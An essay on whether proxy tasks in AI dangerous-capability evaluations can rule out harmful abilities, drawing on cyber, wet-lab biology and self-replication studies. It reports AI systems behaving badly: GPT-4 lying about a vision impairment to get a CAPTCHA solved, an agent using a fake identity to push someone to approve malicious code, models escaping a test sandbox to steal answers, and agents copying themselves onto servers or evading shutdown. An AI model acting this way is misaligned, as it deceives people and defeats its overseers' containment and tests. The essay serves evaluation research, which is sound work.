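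A month later, the security researcher Sean Heelan reported in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* that o3 had found a serious, previously unknown flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. The model had no tools and only read the code. Heelan had been testing it on a similar flaw that had already been found by hand. Given about 3,300 lines of code, o3 found the known flaw in 8 of 100 runs. Given about 12,000 lines, it found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, but some of its other output described the new one.

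This case meets only some of the conditions for an ordering violation. Finding an unknown flaw in Linux surely takes a person more expertise than getting through a two-machine practice network, but OpenAI had called the small network easier than the retailer's network, not easier than finding flaws in Linux. The human help also differed. On the networks, o3 had a full set of hacking tools but had to decide everything itself. For the Linux work, Heelan chose the code, told the model which type of flaw to look for, and read through the reports, of which only about one in 50 was useful.

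The success rates do not clearly show a reversal either. OpenAI later gave o3 another 30 attempts at the small network and reports similar results, which would mean 46 failures in total if none succeeded. A model with a 2% chance per attempt would fail 46 times in a row about 39% of the time, and 2% is close to the rate at which Heelan got useful reports on the larger body of code. So o3 may have been just as likely to succeed at the small network as at finding a flaw in Linux, and succeeded only at the second because Heelan's experiment involved more attempts. Even equal chances would be surprising, given how much harder the Linux task is for people.

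The networks and the Linux code probably tested different abilities. OpenAI writes that the hard part of the retailer's network was exploring it and putting the steps in order, and that none of the individual steps was new. Irregular saw o3 and the smaller o4-mini find a key piece of information and then ignore it. Heelan's task required careful reasoning about code the model had already been given, not a long sequence of actions.

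The same system card also included a better proxy for finding software flaws, and o3 did well on it, solving 59% of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges when given 12 attempts at each. That result gave little reason for reassurance about o3's ability to find flaws. The failures on the networks were relevant to a model acting alone. OpenAI interpreted them that way, and nothing in Heelan's report contradicts that conclusion. But they would have been misleading about an attacker who could do the exploring and leave the code to the model.

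Finding such a flaw is a step in many threat models, so this case is closer to a real harmful step than any of the others. But it is only one step. Heelan did not ask o3 to attack anyone, and developers fixed the flaw.

### Laboratory biology

OpenAI's biology results contain a similar contrast. One test, adapted from the public ProtocolQA set, has 108 short-answer questions about laboratory procedures. Each question describes a well-known published procedure with a glaring error and what went wrong in the experiment, and the test-taker has to suggest a fix. OpenAI gave the questions to 19 scientists with PhDs and at least a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus answers scored 54%.

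OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored below both figures. On a virology troubleshooting test, GPT-5 scored 41.4% in a run by the nonprofit SecureBio, compared with 22.1% for the median expert. The virology test was much harder for experts than the laboratory questions, but GPT-5 did about as well or better on it.

For experts, the laboratory questions were about 0.9 logits (log-odds units) easier than the virology questions. They were no easier for GPT-5, so the relative shift between experts and the model is at least 0.9 logits. In educational testing, a shift of 0.64 logits already counts as moderate to large. The 0.9-logit estimate is rough because different experts took the two tests and the virology questions are multiple-choice.

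A model can score below experts without failing, though. If it can fix a substantial share of faulty procedures, it has some of the ability in question. A version of o3 with web access and without its usual refusals had already beaten the median expert. OpenAI had also changed the laboratory questions from multiple-choice to short-answer to make them harder, and it didn't present them as easier than the virology ones. Both tests are proxies, so comparing them provides no direct evidence about a harmful step.

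In April 2026, OpenAI also treated GPT-5.5 as having High capability in biology and applied the corresponding safeguards, even though the model still scored below the experts' consensus on the laboratory questions.

The contrast looks sharper beside a result from a real laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes how GPT-5 improved a method of cloning DNA, which means getting bacteria to copy a chosen piece of it. In an experiment with harmless material, GPT-5 proposed changes, scientists at the startup Red Queen Bio carried them out, and the model used the results to propose more. From the same amount of DNA, the best combination of changes produced 79 times as many correct copies as the original method.

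GPT-5 worked under very different conditions in the two tests, so the results don't establish that a model that is worse than experts at repairing known procedures can invent better ones. On the test questions, it got no feedback from a laboratory. In the cloning experiment, it proposed 44 variants of one stage of the method over five rounds, learning from each round, and 13 variants of another stage in a single batch. OpenAI then kept the best. When the scientists retested the top eight of the 44 variants, many showed smaller improvements than before. With that many attempts and real measurements to learn from, a model may find a good idea even if most of its ideas are poor.

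The scientists also did all the physical work, though OpenAI did not let them steer the model beyond answering clarifying questions. Laboratory skill can be a serious obstacle, and the experiment did not test whether GPT-5 could help someone who lacked it. OpenAI says the improvements are specific to its setup.

SecureBio had earlier tested GPT-5 on a closely related task, programming a laboratory robot to assemble DNA by a standard method. A version without safety refusals scored 0.15, but people scored only 0.22, so the task was not an easy proxy for the procedure the model later improved 79-fold. It also tests programming a particular machine, which the cloning experiment did not require.

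### A proof no person would write

In all of these cases, the model did roughly what a person would do, though some parts were harder for it than for a person. Barnett and Thiergart's worry that a model might take a route no human would is harder to address. They say this could happen because AI systems learn from different data and in different ways than people do.

The recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is a harmless illustration. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. It had 17 million lines, more than any mathematician would write by hand, and was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities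 certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes computer checks that also confirmed a 76,000-line version from five days later, so most of the original length was unnecessary.

A model could fail to write a convincing outline of a proof of the hypothesis and still prove it by working through an enormous number of small steps, with a computer checking each one. A developer who had wanted to show in advance that a model could not prove the hypothesis might have thought writing the outline was a good, easier proxy, because a mathematician would normally have a short outline of the argument before filling in millions of details.

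There is no report that Claude failed such a proxy, so the proof isn't an ordering violation. Claude also had human help. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz relays Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge contributed at least part of the argument's direction, which is what the outline would have tested. Even if Claude had been unable to write the outline, it could have worked from Alpöge's.

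## Can a model pass a hard proxy and still not deliver the real step?

The best evidence of the opposite mismatch comes from biology, where models have done very well on a hard proxy task but helped much less with practical work. The proxy is the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test on which GPT-5 scored 41.4%. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took it. In a randomized trial in a real laboratory that summer, beginners with access to o3 and similar models completed the full set of tasks no more often than beginners who had only the internet.

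### A test on which experts score 22%

The questions ask how to solve problems that come up in virology experiments. Each question has 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Random guessing would get a four-statement question right about 6% of the time and a ten-statement question right about 0.1% of the time. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look up anything, but could not ask colleagues or language models. Virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and the best model scored 43.8% (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*).

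The test is much harder than growing cells in a dish if difficulty is measured by how often experts succeed, since trained laboratory workers grow cells routinely. A developer who ranked tasks this way would expect a model that does well on the test to be able to guide a beginner through ordinary laboratory work.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that might have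 blocked some answers.

Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA into plasmids, and producing a harmless virus. Participants also had to pipette small amounts of liquid accurately and measure the concentration of an RNA sample. They received goals but no instructions, chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists grading the samples did not know which group they came from.

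The table shows the share of each group that completed each task. The figures for single tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial. The last two columns show the completion rates Hong and colleagues assumed for the core tasks when they decided how many people to recruit.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Expected, internet only | Expected, with models |
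|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | – | – |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 53% | 58% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 58.5% | 85.5% |
| Producing virus | 12% | 18% | 42% | 63% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | – | – |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 18.8% | 40.4% |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with models and five without (P = 0.759). If the models had no effect, a result at least this favorable to them would occur about 76% of the time.

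None of the differences on single tasks was statistically significant either. The difference on growing cells came closest to significance (P = 0.059), and people with models succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on this task was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues made several comparisons and did not correct for how many they made.

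Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with models was ahead at 21 of them and behind only at the last step of assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to persist. In a statistical model of people's progress, the probability that the models helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

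Even the trial's designers had trouble ordering steps by difficulty. For virus production, they set an intermediate milestone of getting a marker gene working in more than 25% of the cells. After the trial, but before they knew who was in which group, Hong and colleagues relaxed the criterion for completing the task. In the group with models, 14 people completed the task by that criterion but only 10 reached the milestone, so the milestone turned out to be harder than the task.

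### How much could the trial have missed?

Because so few people finished, the result for the whole workflow is very imprecise. If two more people with models had finished, that group would have been ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%. With the success rates they actually saw, they estimate the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It would probably have missed a doubling, which could matter a great deal if the task were making a dangerous virus.

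Pooling all five tasks gives a more precise estimate. Hong and colleagues calculate that models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main one. Together, the two analyses are good evidence against a very large effect, but not against a modest one.

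### Experts misjudged what beginners would find hard

The expected rates in the table ranked the core tasks in the wrong order of difficulty. Hong and colleagues expected assembling DNA to be the easiest of the three and thought models would help with it most, raising the success rate by 27 percentage points. It was far harder than growing cells, and models did not help people finish it. The researchers expected models to add only 5 points for growing cells, but the actual difference was about 14.

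Outside forecasters were too optimistic as well. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks with only the internet and 27% with models. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

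The virologists greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed with only the internet. They expected models to raise that number by a third, whereas superforecasters expected it to double. The virologists' forecast was very close to the 1.32-fold increase that Hong and colleagues later estimated for the core tasks, although that estimate is uncertain. The virologists may have understood fairly well how much models help, and mainly underestimated how hard their own routine work is for someone who has never done it. This is a problem for developers, who often rely on experts to judge how difficult a harmful step would be.

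Learning the results changed forecasters' views of the danger only a little. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters expected 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026.

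### Wrong advice as well as unskilled hands

Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text, probably explains part of the result. But a later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), found that the models also gave a lot of bad advice. Researchers from SecureBio and the research institute RAND went through the participants' notebooks and their conversations with models for the analysis.

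Before doing anything by hand in the DNA task, participants had to work out which of 17 DNA fragments would fit together into the two target plasmids, which only requires comparing sequences on a screen. In the group with models, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many had ordered several fragments, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 people used the wrong fragments and four more used the wrong method. Of the 29 others, who could have succeeded, 12 did.

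The success rate at the hands-on part could therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. If all 60 people had started with the right fragments and method and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the people who chose wrongly may also have been less skilled at the hands-on work. The count also covers only the group with models, so it does not show how much bad advice reduced their success compared with the internet group.

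Models that beat specialists on the virology test gave poor advice about a different biology problem that also required no physical work, which makes the test look like an even worse guide to difficulty. Rodriguez and colleagues had expected the models to get this step right if people gave them enough context.

They also found that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. The models in the trial are now old, and even GPT-5 was available only in the second half. No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models, so the 5.2% figure is weak evidence of what a beginner could do today.

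According to an analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than people claim, and current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Accurate guidance would remove one of the obstacles in the trial, but more than half of the people who had the right fragments and method still failed to assemble the DNA.

### A small trial at Los Alamos

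An earlier pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), found weak evidence that models help. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a task that took three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five without. If the model made no difference, a result at least this favorable to it would occur by chance about 26% of the time.

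Four people with o1 had succeeded after a second attempt. The paper gives the total for the other group as three, although the successes it describes add up to two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably made the two groups more alike.

In the pilot's early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Finding the right button is easy for someone who knows the machine, and no virology exam would test it, but a beginner can't continue without finding it. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that o1 seemed to solve this problem, although its long answers slowed people down.

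### The same kind of help at a computer

Models help beginners much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, and others also had models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which people in the Active Site trial also used.

Models made the novices about three and a half times as accurate, raising their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores.

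Novices using models often scored lower than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3%, experts 32.5%, and the best model alone 49.2%. On the virology test, novices with models scored 27.7%, well below the best model's 43.8% in the original study. Many participants tried to check the models' answers, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may have trusted the models too little. One exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, on which novices with models outscored every model alone, though a few participants had found some of its questions online.

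Adding a novice therefore had different effects in the two studies. In the computer study, the novice could only pass on the model's answer, improve it or make it worse, and often made it worse. In the laboratory study, the novice had to do all the physical work, and the model could help only with advice the novice could understand and follow. The studies also used different people and problems, so the setting may not explain the whole difference in uplift.

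### What this does to the inability argument

This kind of mismatch is less dangerous for the inability argument. A developer might wrongly take a high score on the virology test as proof that beginners can now make viruses. It may then add safeguards earlier than necessary and block some legitimate research, but this mistake will not lead it to release a dangerous model that it thinks is harmless.

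The trial is also compatible with the virology test being a valid proxy, because the inability argument applies only when a model fails the proxy. If a proxy is easy, we would expect many models to pass it and still be unable to do the harmful step. The trial does undermine the use of expert scores to rank tasks by difficulty. By those scores, the virology test is far harder than routine laboratory work, but much of the routine work was harder than the test for a beginner with a model.

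If expert difficulty puts some tasks too high, it may put others too low. Growing cells could be an example. Models seemed to help most with this task, and participants had little trouble getting step-by-step instructions for it. A much weaker model might write good enough instructions for growing cells and still fail nearly every question on the virology test. Its low score would then give false reassurance about that step. The trial could not test this, because Active Site chose models that did well on biology tests.

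Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, argues in an essay for METR that companies can no longer use biology tests to help rule out risk, as they could when models scored below experts. Models now score above experts on most of these tests, but the scores can't establish how large the risk is. Righetti wants randomized trials roughly every six months to check what the scores mean in practice. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Time is a bigger obstacle than money, since developers released four new leading models while the trial was running.

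Righetti also warns that trials may underestimate what models make possible, because participants can be slow to learn how to use them. For example, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, though a photograph might help a model identify what went wrong. Hong and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation, since people who used models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. But if Righetti is right, a developer who relied on the trial to dismiss high test scores could underestimate the risk.

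Developers can also build proxies from ordinary laboratory work instead of questions that are hard for experts. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 such tasks in November 2026. They involve interpreting raw experimental data, which can include ambiguous images and conflicting observations that rarely appear in published figures. This should make the test more realistic, but the tasks still leave out the physical work.

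### Are novices the right people to test?

One objection to both studies is that complete beginners are not the most worrying users. Someone with laboratory training already has many of the practical skills the participants lacked. Chan and colleagues think people with university-level training in biology may gain more from models than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They expect specialists to gain mainly speed and help with troubleshooting. They expect well-funded state programs to gain less in relative terms, though even a small improvement there could be important.

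The Active Site results fit this objection. The models recommended the wrong DNA fragments, and many beginners used them, but a trained biologist might have noticed the mistake. Hong and colleagues add that experts wrote the biology test questions in technical language, so a high score may reflect a model's usefulness to experts better than its usefulness to novices.

There is little direct evidence about trained users. Scientists who carried out GPT-5's suggestions greatly improved a DNA cloning method, and Chan and colleagues describe junior researchers who edited genes successfully with help from an AI system called CRISPR-GPT. However, Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. There appears to be no published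 randomized trial in which trained biologists do laboratory work with and without models. Righetti wants researchers to start designing such trials now, but expects them to be much harder to run because teams of experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work itself could be dangerous.

Novices still matter because there are so many of them. Suppose, for illustration, that models raise the chance of a successful attack from 0.01% to 0.02% for each of 10,000 novices, and from 10% to 15% for each of 50 experts. We would then expect one more successful attack by novices and 2.5 more by experts. With 100,000 novices, we would expect ten more by novices, and they would be the larger concern.

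Which steps are hardest may also differ between novices and experts. For a trained virologist, growing cells is routine, and a troubleshooting problem that most colleagues can't solve could be what holds up the project. The virology test might then be quite a good proxy for experts, and a high score could mean that a model would help them even if it wouldn't help novices.

Equipment can also change whether the proxy or the real step is harder. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which o4-mini, a smaller model from the same generation as o3, wrote programs that successfully directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. For an attacker with access to such a robot, part of the work that most of the beginners failed at would become a programming task.

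## Do the easy parts of a harmful plan block a model that fails them?

The best defense of proxy tasks that people find easy is that most harmful plans need many steps to go right in a row, and some of those steps are easy for almost anyone, such as answering a phone call or opening an account. A model that can find software flaws most experts would miss, but cannot get through a sign-up form, will fail at a plan that requires both.

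This defense requires only that the proxy task be a necessary part of the plan, so people and models don't have to agree about which tasks are difficult. The defense is stronger for longer plans, because small failure rates compound. A model with a 90% chance of completing each of 20 independent steps would complete all 20 only about 12% of the time.

### One weak step out of five

Suppose a plan has five necessary steps, and only the last is easy for people. A model's chances at the five steps are 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05. If success at one step doesn't affect the others, the model completes the plan about 3% of the time:

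0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05 ≈ 0.03

If a person does the last step instead, with a 0.98 chance of success, the plan works about 60% of the time:

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.98 ≈ 0.60

The contrast remains even if the steps affect one another. A plan cannot succeed more often than its least reliable step, so the model alone succeeds at most 5% of the time. With the person's help, the steps' chances of failure add up to 47%, so the plan succeeds at least 53% of the time.

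The 3% figure applies if the model gets only one try at the last step. If it could try that step 20 times independently without restarting the plan, it would complete the plan about 39% of the time. Repeated attempts would help less if they all failed for the same reason.

### When a person does the easy step

For misuse, a model's failure at a task anyone can do is the least reassuring kind, because the attacker or an accomplice can do that task instead. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder. Criminals, laboratories and states each start with some of the rungs, such as money, materials or expertise, and AI can add some of the missing ones. Failing to supply a rung the attacker already has does not make a model less dangerous.

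The result depends heavily on which step the model is weak at, as the table shows. In the second row, the model has a 5% chance of completing the fourth step, which is hard for people, and an 80% chance of completing the easy last step.

| Where the model has only a 5% chance | Model alone | With a person who does the easy step |
|---|---|---|
| The step that is easy for people | 3% | 60% |
| A step that is hard for people | 3% | 4% |

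The model alone does equally badly in both cases, so a test of the whole plan without human help would not tell them apart.

Needing an accomplice still limits an attacker. One person can answer a few phone calls a day but not one for each of 10,000 victims, and an accomplice might go to the police. The step also has to be easy for the people the attacker can recruit, and many beginners in the Active Site trial failed at routine laboratory work.

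For steps that people find easy, the example suggests the opposite of Barnett and Thiergart's view that proxies are easier to justify for misuse than for AI systems acting on their own. The model's failure at the last step limits what it can do alone, but a developer can learn almost nothing from that failure about what a criminal could do with the model. The harm may still require success at the proxy, but an accomplice can succeed in the model's place.

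The claim is more plausible for steps that are hard for people. Criminals mostly use methods that people already know, so evaluators with enough expertise could work out which steps a particular attacker cannot do without help. If the model fails those steps too, the attack is unlikely to work. Evaluators would find it harder to be confident that an AI system acting alone has no way around a step.

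### A model that has to act alone

Clymer and colleagues suggested opening a Mechanical Turk account as a proxy for an AI system earning money and copying itself online. A model might get stuck at a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, but it might be able to hire someone to solve it.

Researchers tried this in early tests of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI's description, which Vice quoted, ends with a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, giving the model the answer to a CAPTCHA. *The TaskRabbit example*, by ARC Evals, the group that ran the test and later became METR, gives a fuller account. The researchers told GPT-4 that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and should hire a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a paid service that solves them. They gave it a TaskRabbit account and a debit card with $250, and a researcher carried out its browsing commands.

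GPT-4 wrote the job description and offered $20, and the worker soon opened the account. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it faced another CAPTCHA and planned to pass it to another copy of itself, which couldn't have seen it either. A researcher replaced this plan with a hint to ask the worker again. The worker asked whether GPT-4 was a robot, and it claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker gave the answer, but the CAPTCHA had timed out by the time GPT-4 went to enter it, and the researchers stopped there.

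The test shows that someone may do the part of a plan that needs a human for less than $30 without knowing what it is for. It is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 could have arranged this by itself, since the researchers supplied the idea, the money and the first account. A model that needs an account to hire people cannot hire someone to open that first account, so a sign-up form may still be an obstacle.

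Hiring has become easier for AI agents since then. Fortune (2026) describes a café run by Andon Labs' AI agents, where the lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers. But the agents still rely on people for a legal identity. At the company's San Francisco shop, an agent chose the two workers, and Andon Labs formally employs them.

RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026 for AI agents to hire people, now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 job listings visible on one day that month. Of these, 99 had come through software interfaces rather than the website. Eight listings involved fraud with accounts or login details, paying a median of $13 per worker, and four involved identity impersonation, paying a median of $60 an hour. A model might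 be unable to do these kinds of steps without hiring someone.

People can also post jobs through a software interface, so the study cannot show that any AI system was acting alone. The listings also don't show that workers did the jobs, since 35 of the 37 marked as completed had no worker recorded. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, says researchers need to repeat the study on other platforms and over time before generalizing about how common such listings are.

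People may also refuse to help. CRN's *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* reports that an agent in a UK AI Security Institute test used a fake identity to press a real person to approve malicious code, although nobody had asked it to. The person noticed and refused. The agent was asking for help with the harmful part of its plan, whereas the TaskRabbit worker saw only a small job that looked harmless. Steps that are easy for people, such as opening an account, often look harmless on their own, so they may be the easiest to get help with.

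Even unreliable help can matter. In the five-step example, the whole plan would have a 10% chance of succeeding if the model had only about a 16% chance of getting someone to complete the last step.

A model may also find a way to skip a step. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to CSIS, the models obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. A model that could not solve one of the test problems might still have been able to steal the answer, so failing to solve the problem would not have shown that it could not get the answer.

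### What stopped models from copying themselves

Self-replication tests give some direct evidence on whether steps that people find easy hold models back. The UK AI Security Institute tests parts of self-replication separately, such as passing identity checks for financial services and buying computing power. On 11 of these evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, where a Mechanical Turk account would help. They did worse at copying themselves onto the new computers and keeping access to them. However, these tasks are simplified, and real identity checks may be harder to pass.

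*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested most of the process in one sequence. A model had to break into a practice server, copy a language model's weights onto it, start the copy and get a response from it. Claude and GPT models cannot access their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). The table shows the share of runs that reached each stage, excluding runs in which the model refused.

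| Model | Took full control of the server | Copied the weights | Started the copy | Got a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 96% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 91% | 26% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 94% | 81% | 33% | 33% |

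The older models nearly always broke in but then failed at what looks like ordinary system administration. This fits the defense well, since a few routine steps kept the overall success rate close to zero. But Air and colleagues did not measure how hard the steps were for people, and they made the break-in easy. The server had one flaw and no defenses, and its administrator page displayed the login details. The routine part also involved moving about 119 gigabytes of data.

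One of the failures was at a step that is certainly easy for people. Air and colleagues told Qwen3.5-122B to launch a second agent to do the copying and gave it the exact command, with only the login details to fill in. The model took control of the first server in 30 runs but launched the second agent in only 15 of them.

An accomplice could have removed most of these obstacles. Opus 4 broke in every time, so if a competent administrator had done the rest, the success rate would have been close to the administrator's own instead of 6%. In an attack meant to spread from machine to machine, the administrator would have to repeat this work on every machine, unless they had automated it beforehand.

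The obstacles also disappeared quickly, with success rising from 6% to 81% in the nine months between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. When a model can already do every other step, its chance of completing the whole plan rises in proportion to its success at the weak one. In the five-step example, raising success at the last step from 5% to 50% would raise success at the whole plan from 3% to 31%. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the margin of safety partly by testing the components of a task, and in a plan like this one, all of the margin comes from a single component.

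Some steps that looked necessary turned out not to be. On a second practice server, Qwen3.5-122B took full control in 107 of 114 runs but logged in with the stolen details in only 90, although Air and colleagues had listed logging in as the earlier step. The server's flaw let the model run commands directly, without logging in. Some agents, most often Opus 4.6, also downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, unprompted, instead of copying them from the first machine. A human expert could easily have thought of either shortcut. If evaluators can overlook routes this ordinary, they will probably overlook some that only an AI system would think of.

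In other cases, a model may need only a little advice. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, put models in charge of an online service while an automatic process kept shutting down the running copies. To keep the service going, a model had to set up a separate deployment that the process couldn't reach. Of the 21 models and settings tested, 18 started new copies, but 11 of those 18 never set up a separate deployment and kept adding copies where the process would shut them down again. The instructions did not tell the models to move the service, so these failures don't show that the models were unable to move it, and one sentence of advice from a person might have been enough. All of these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

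For newer models, the main obstacles seem to be steps that are also hard for people. Air and colleagues think the biggest obstacle outside the laboratory is finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable chips. Their tests gave the models the server's address. A closed model acting alone would also have to steal or recreate its own weights. A criminal using an open-weight model can skip that step. The experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using such agents than about AI systems acting on their own.

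## How can the assumed ordering be checked?

The ordering violations described so far turned up in tests that developers ran for other reasons. A developer could also look for them deliberately by giving many models both the proxy and a harmless task that is as hard for models as the real step, then counting how many fail the proxy but complete the harmless task. If the real step is finding a flaw in a power company's software, the harmless task might be finding a similar flaw, since fixed, in an old version of a public program.

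### Counting violations

Suppose 40 models attempt both tasks, with these invented results.

| | Does the harder task | Fails the harder task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the proxy | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Fails the proxy | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Total | 16 | 24 | 40 |

On average the ordering looks right, since 55% of the models pass the proxy and only 40% do the harder task. But the inability argument concerns only the 18 models that fail the proxy, and four of them (22%) can do the harder task. For these four, the proxy gives false reassurance. The ten models that pass only the proxy are consistent with the ordering.

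The 22% is based on only 18 models, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 6% to 48%. Even if none of the 18 had done the harder task, the 95% upper bound on the rate of false reassurance would be about 15%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 models that fail the proxy, with none doing the harder task. These bounds assume that the models are independent, but many share training data and methods, and some are versions of one another. If the 18 models provided only as much information as six independent ones, the 15% bound would rise to 39%.

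Some violations could be luck. If each model had one attempt at each task and the gap was two logits, about one in eight of the models that succeeded at only one task would have succeeded at the harder one. In the table, 4 of 14 did, and luck would produce four or more about 8% of the time. Repeated attempts would help to settle this, because luck would not explain a model failing the proxy 20 times and then completing the harder task in half its attempts.

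The rate also depends on which models the developer includes. Adding 40 old models that fail both tasks would lower it from 22% (4 of 18) to 7% (4 of 58) without making the proxy better. The count should therefore cover only models about as capable as the one the developer wants to release. Unlike a check for differential item functioning, this check needs no human results, but it can't show that a new kind of model will behave like the earlier ones.

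The test also depends on the harmless task being no harder for models than the real step. If it is harder, some models that could do the real step will fail the harmless task, and the developer will miss violations. So the developer still has to assume how the two compare in difficulty, which is easier to defend if the task closely resembles the step. A close resemblance is probably easier to arrange for software than for biology.

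### A margin of safety

A developer that can't run such a test could instead leave a large margin for error. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a model on progressively easier versions of the dangerous task, such as carrying out a cyberattack without help. The margin is the difference in difficulty between the hardest version the model can do and the dangerous task itself.

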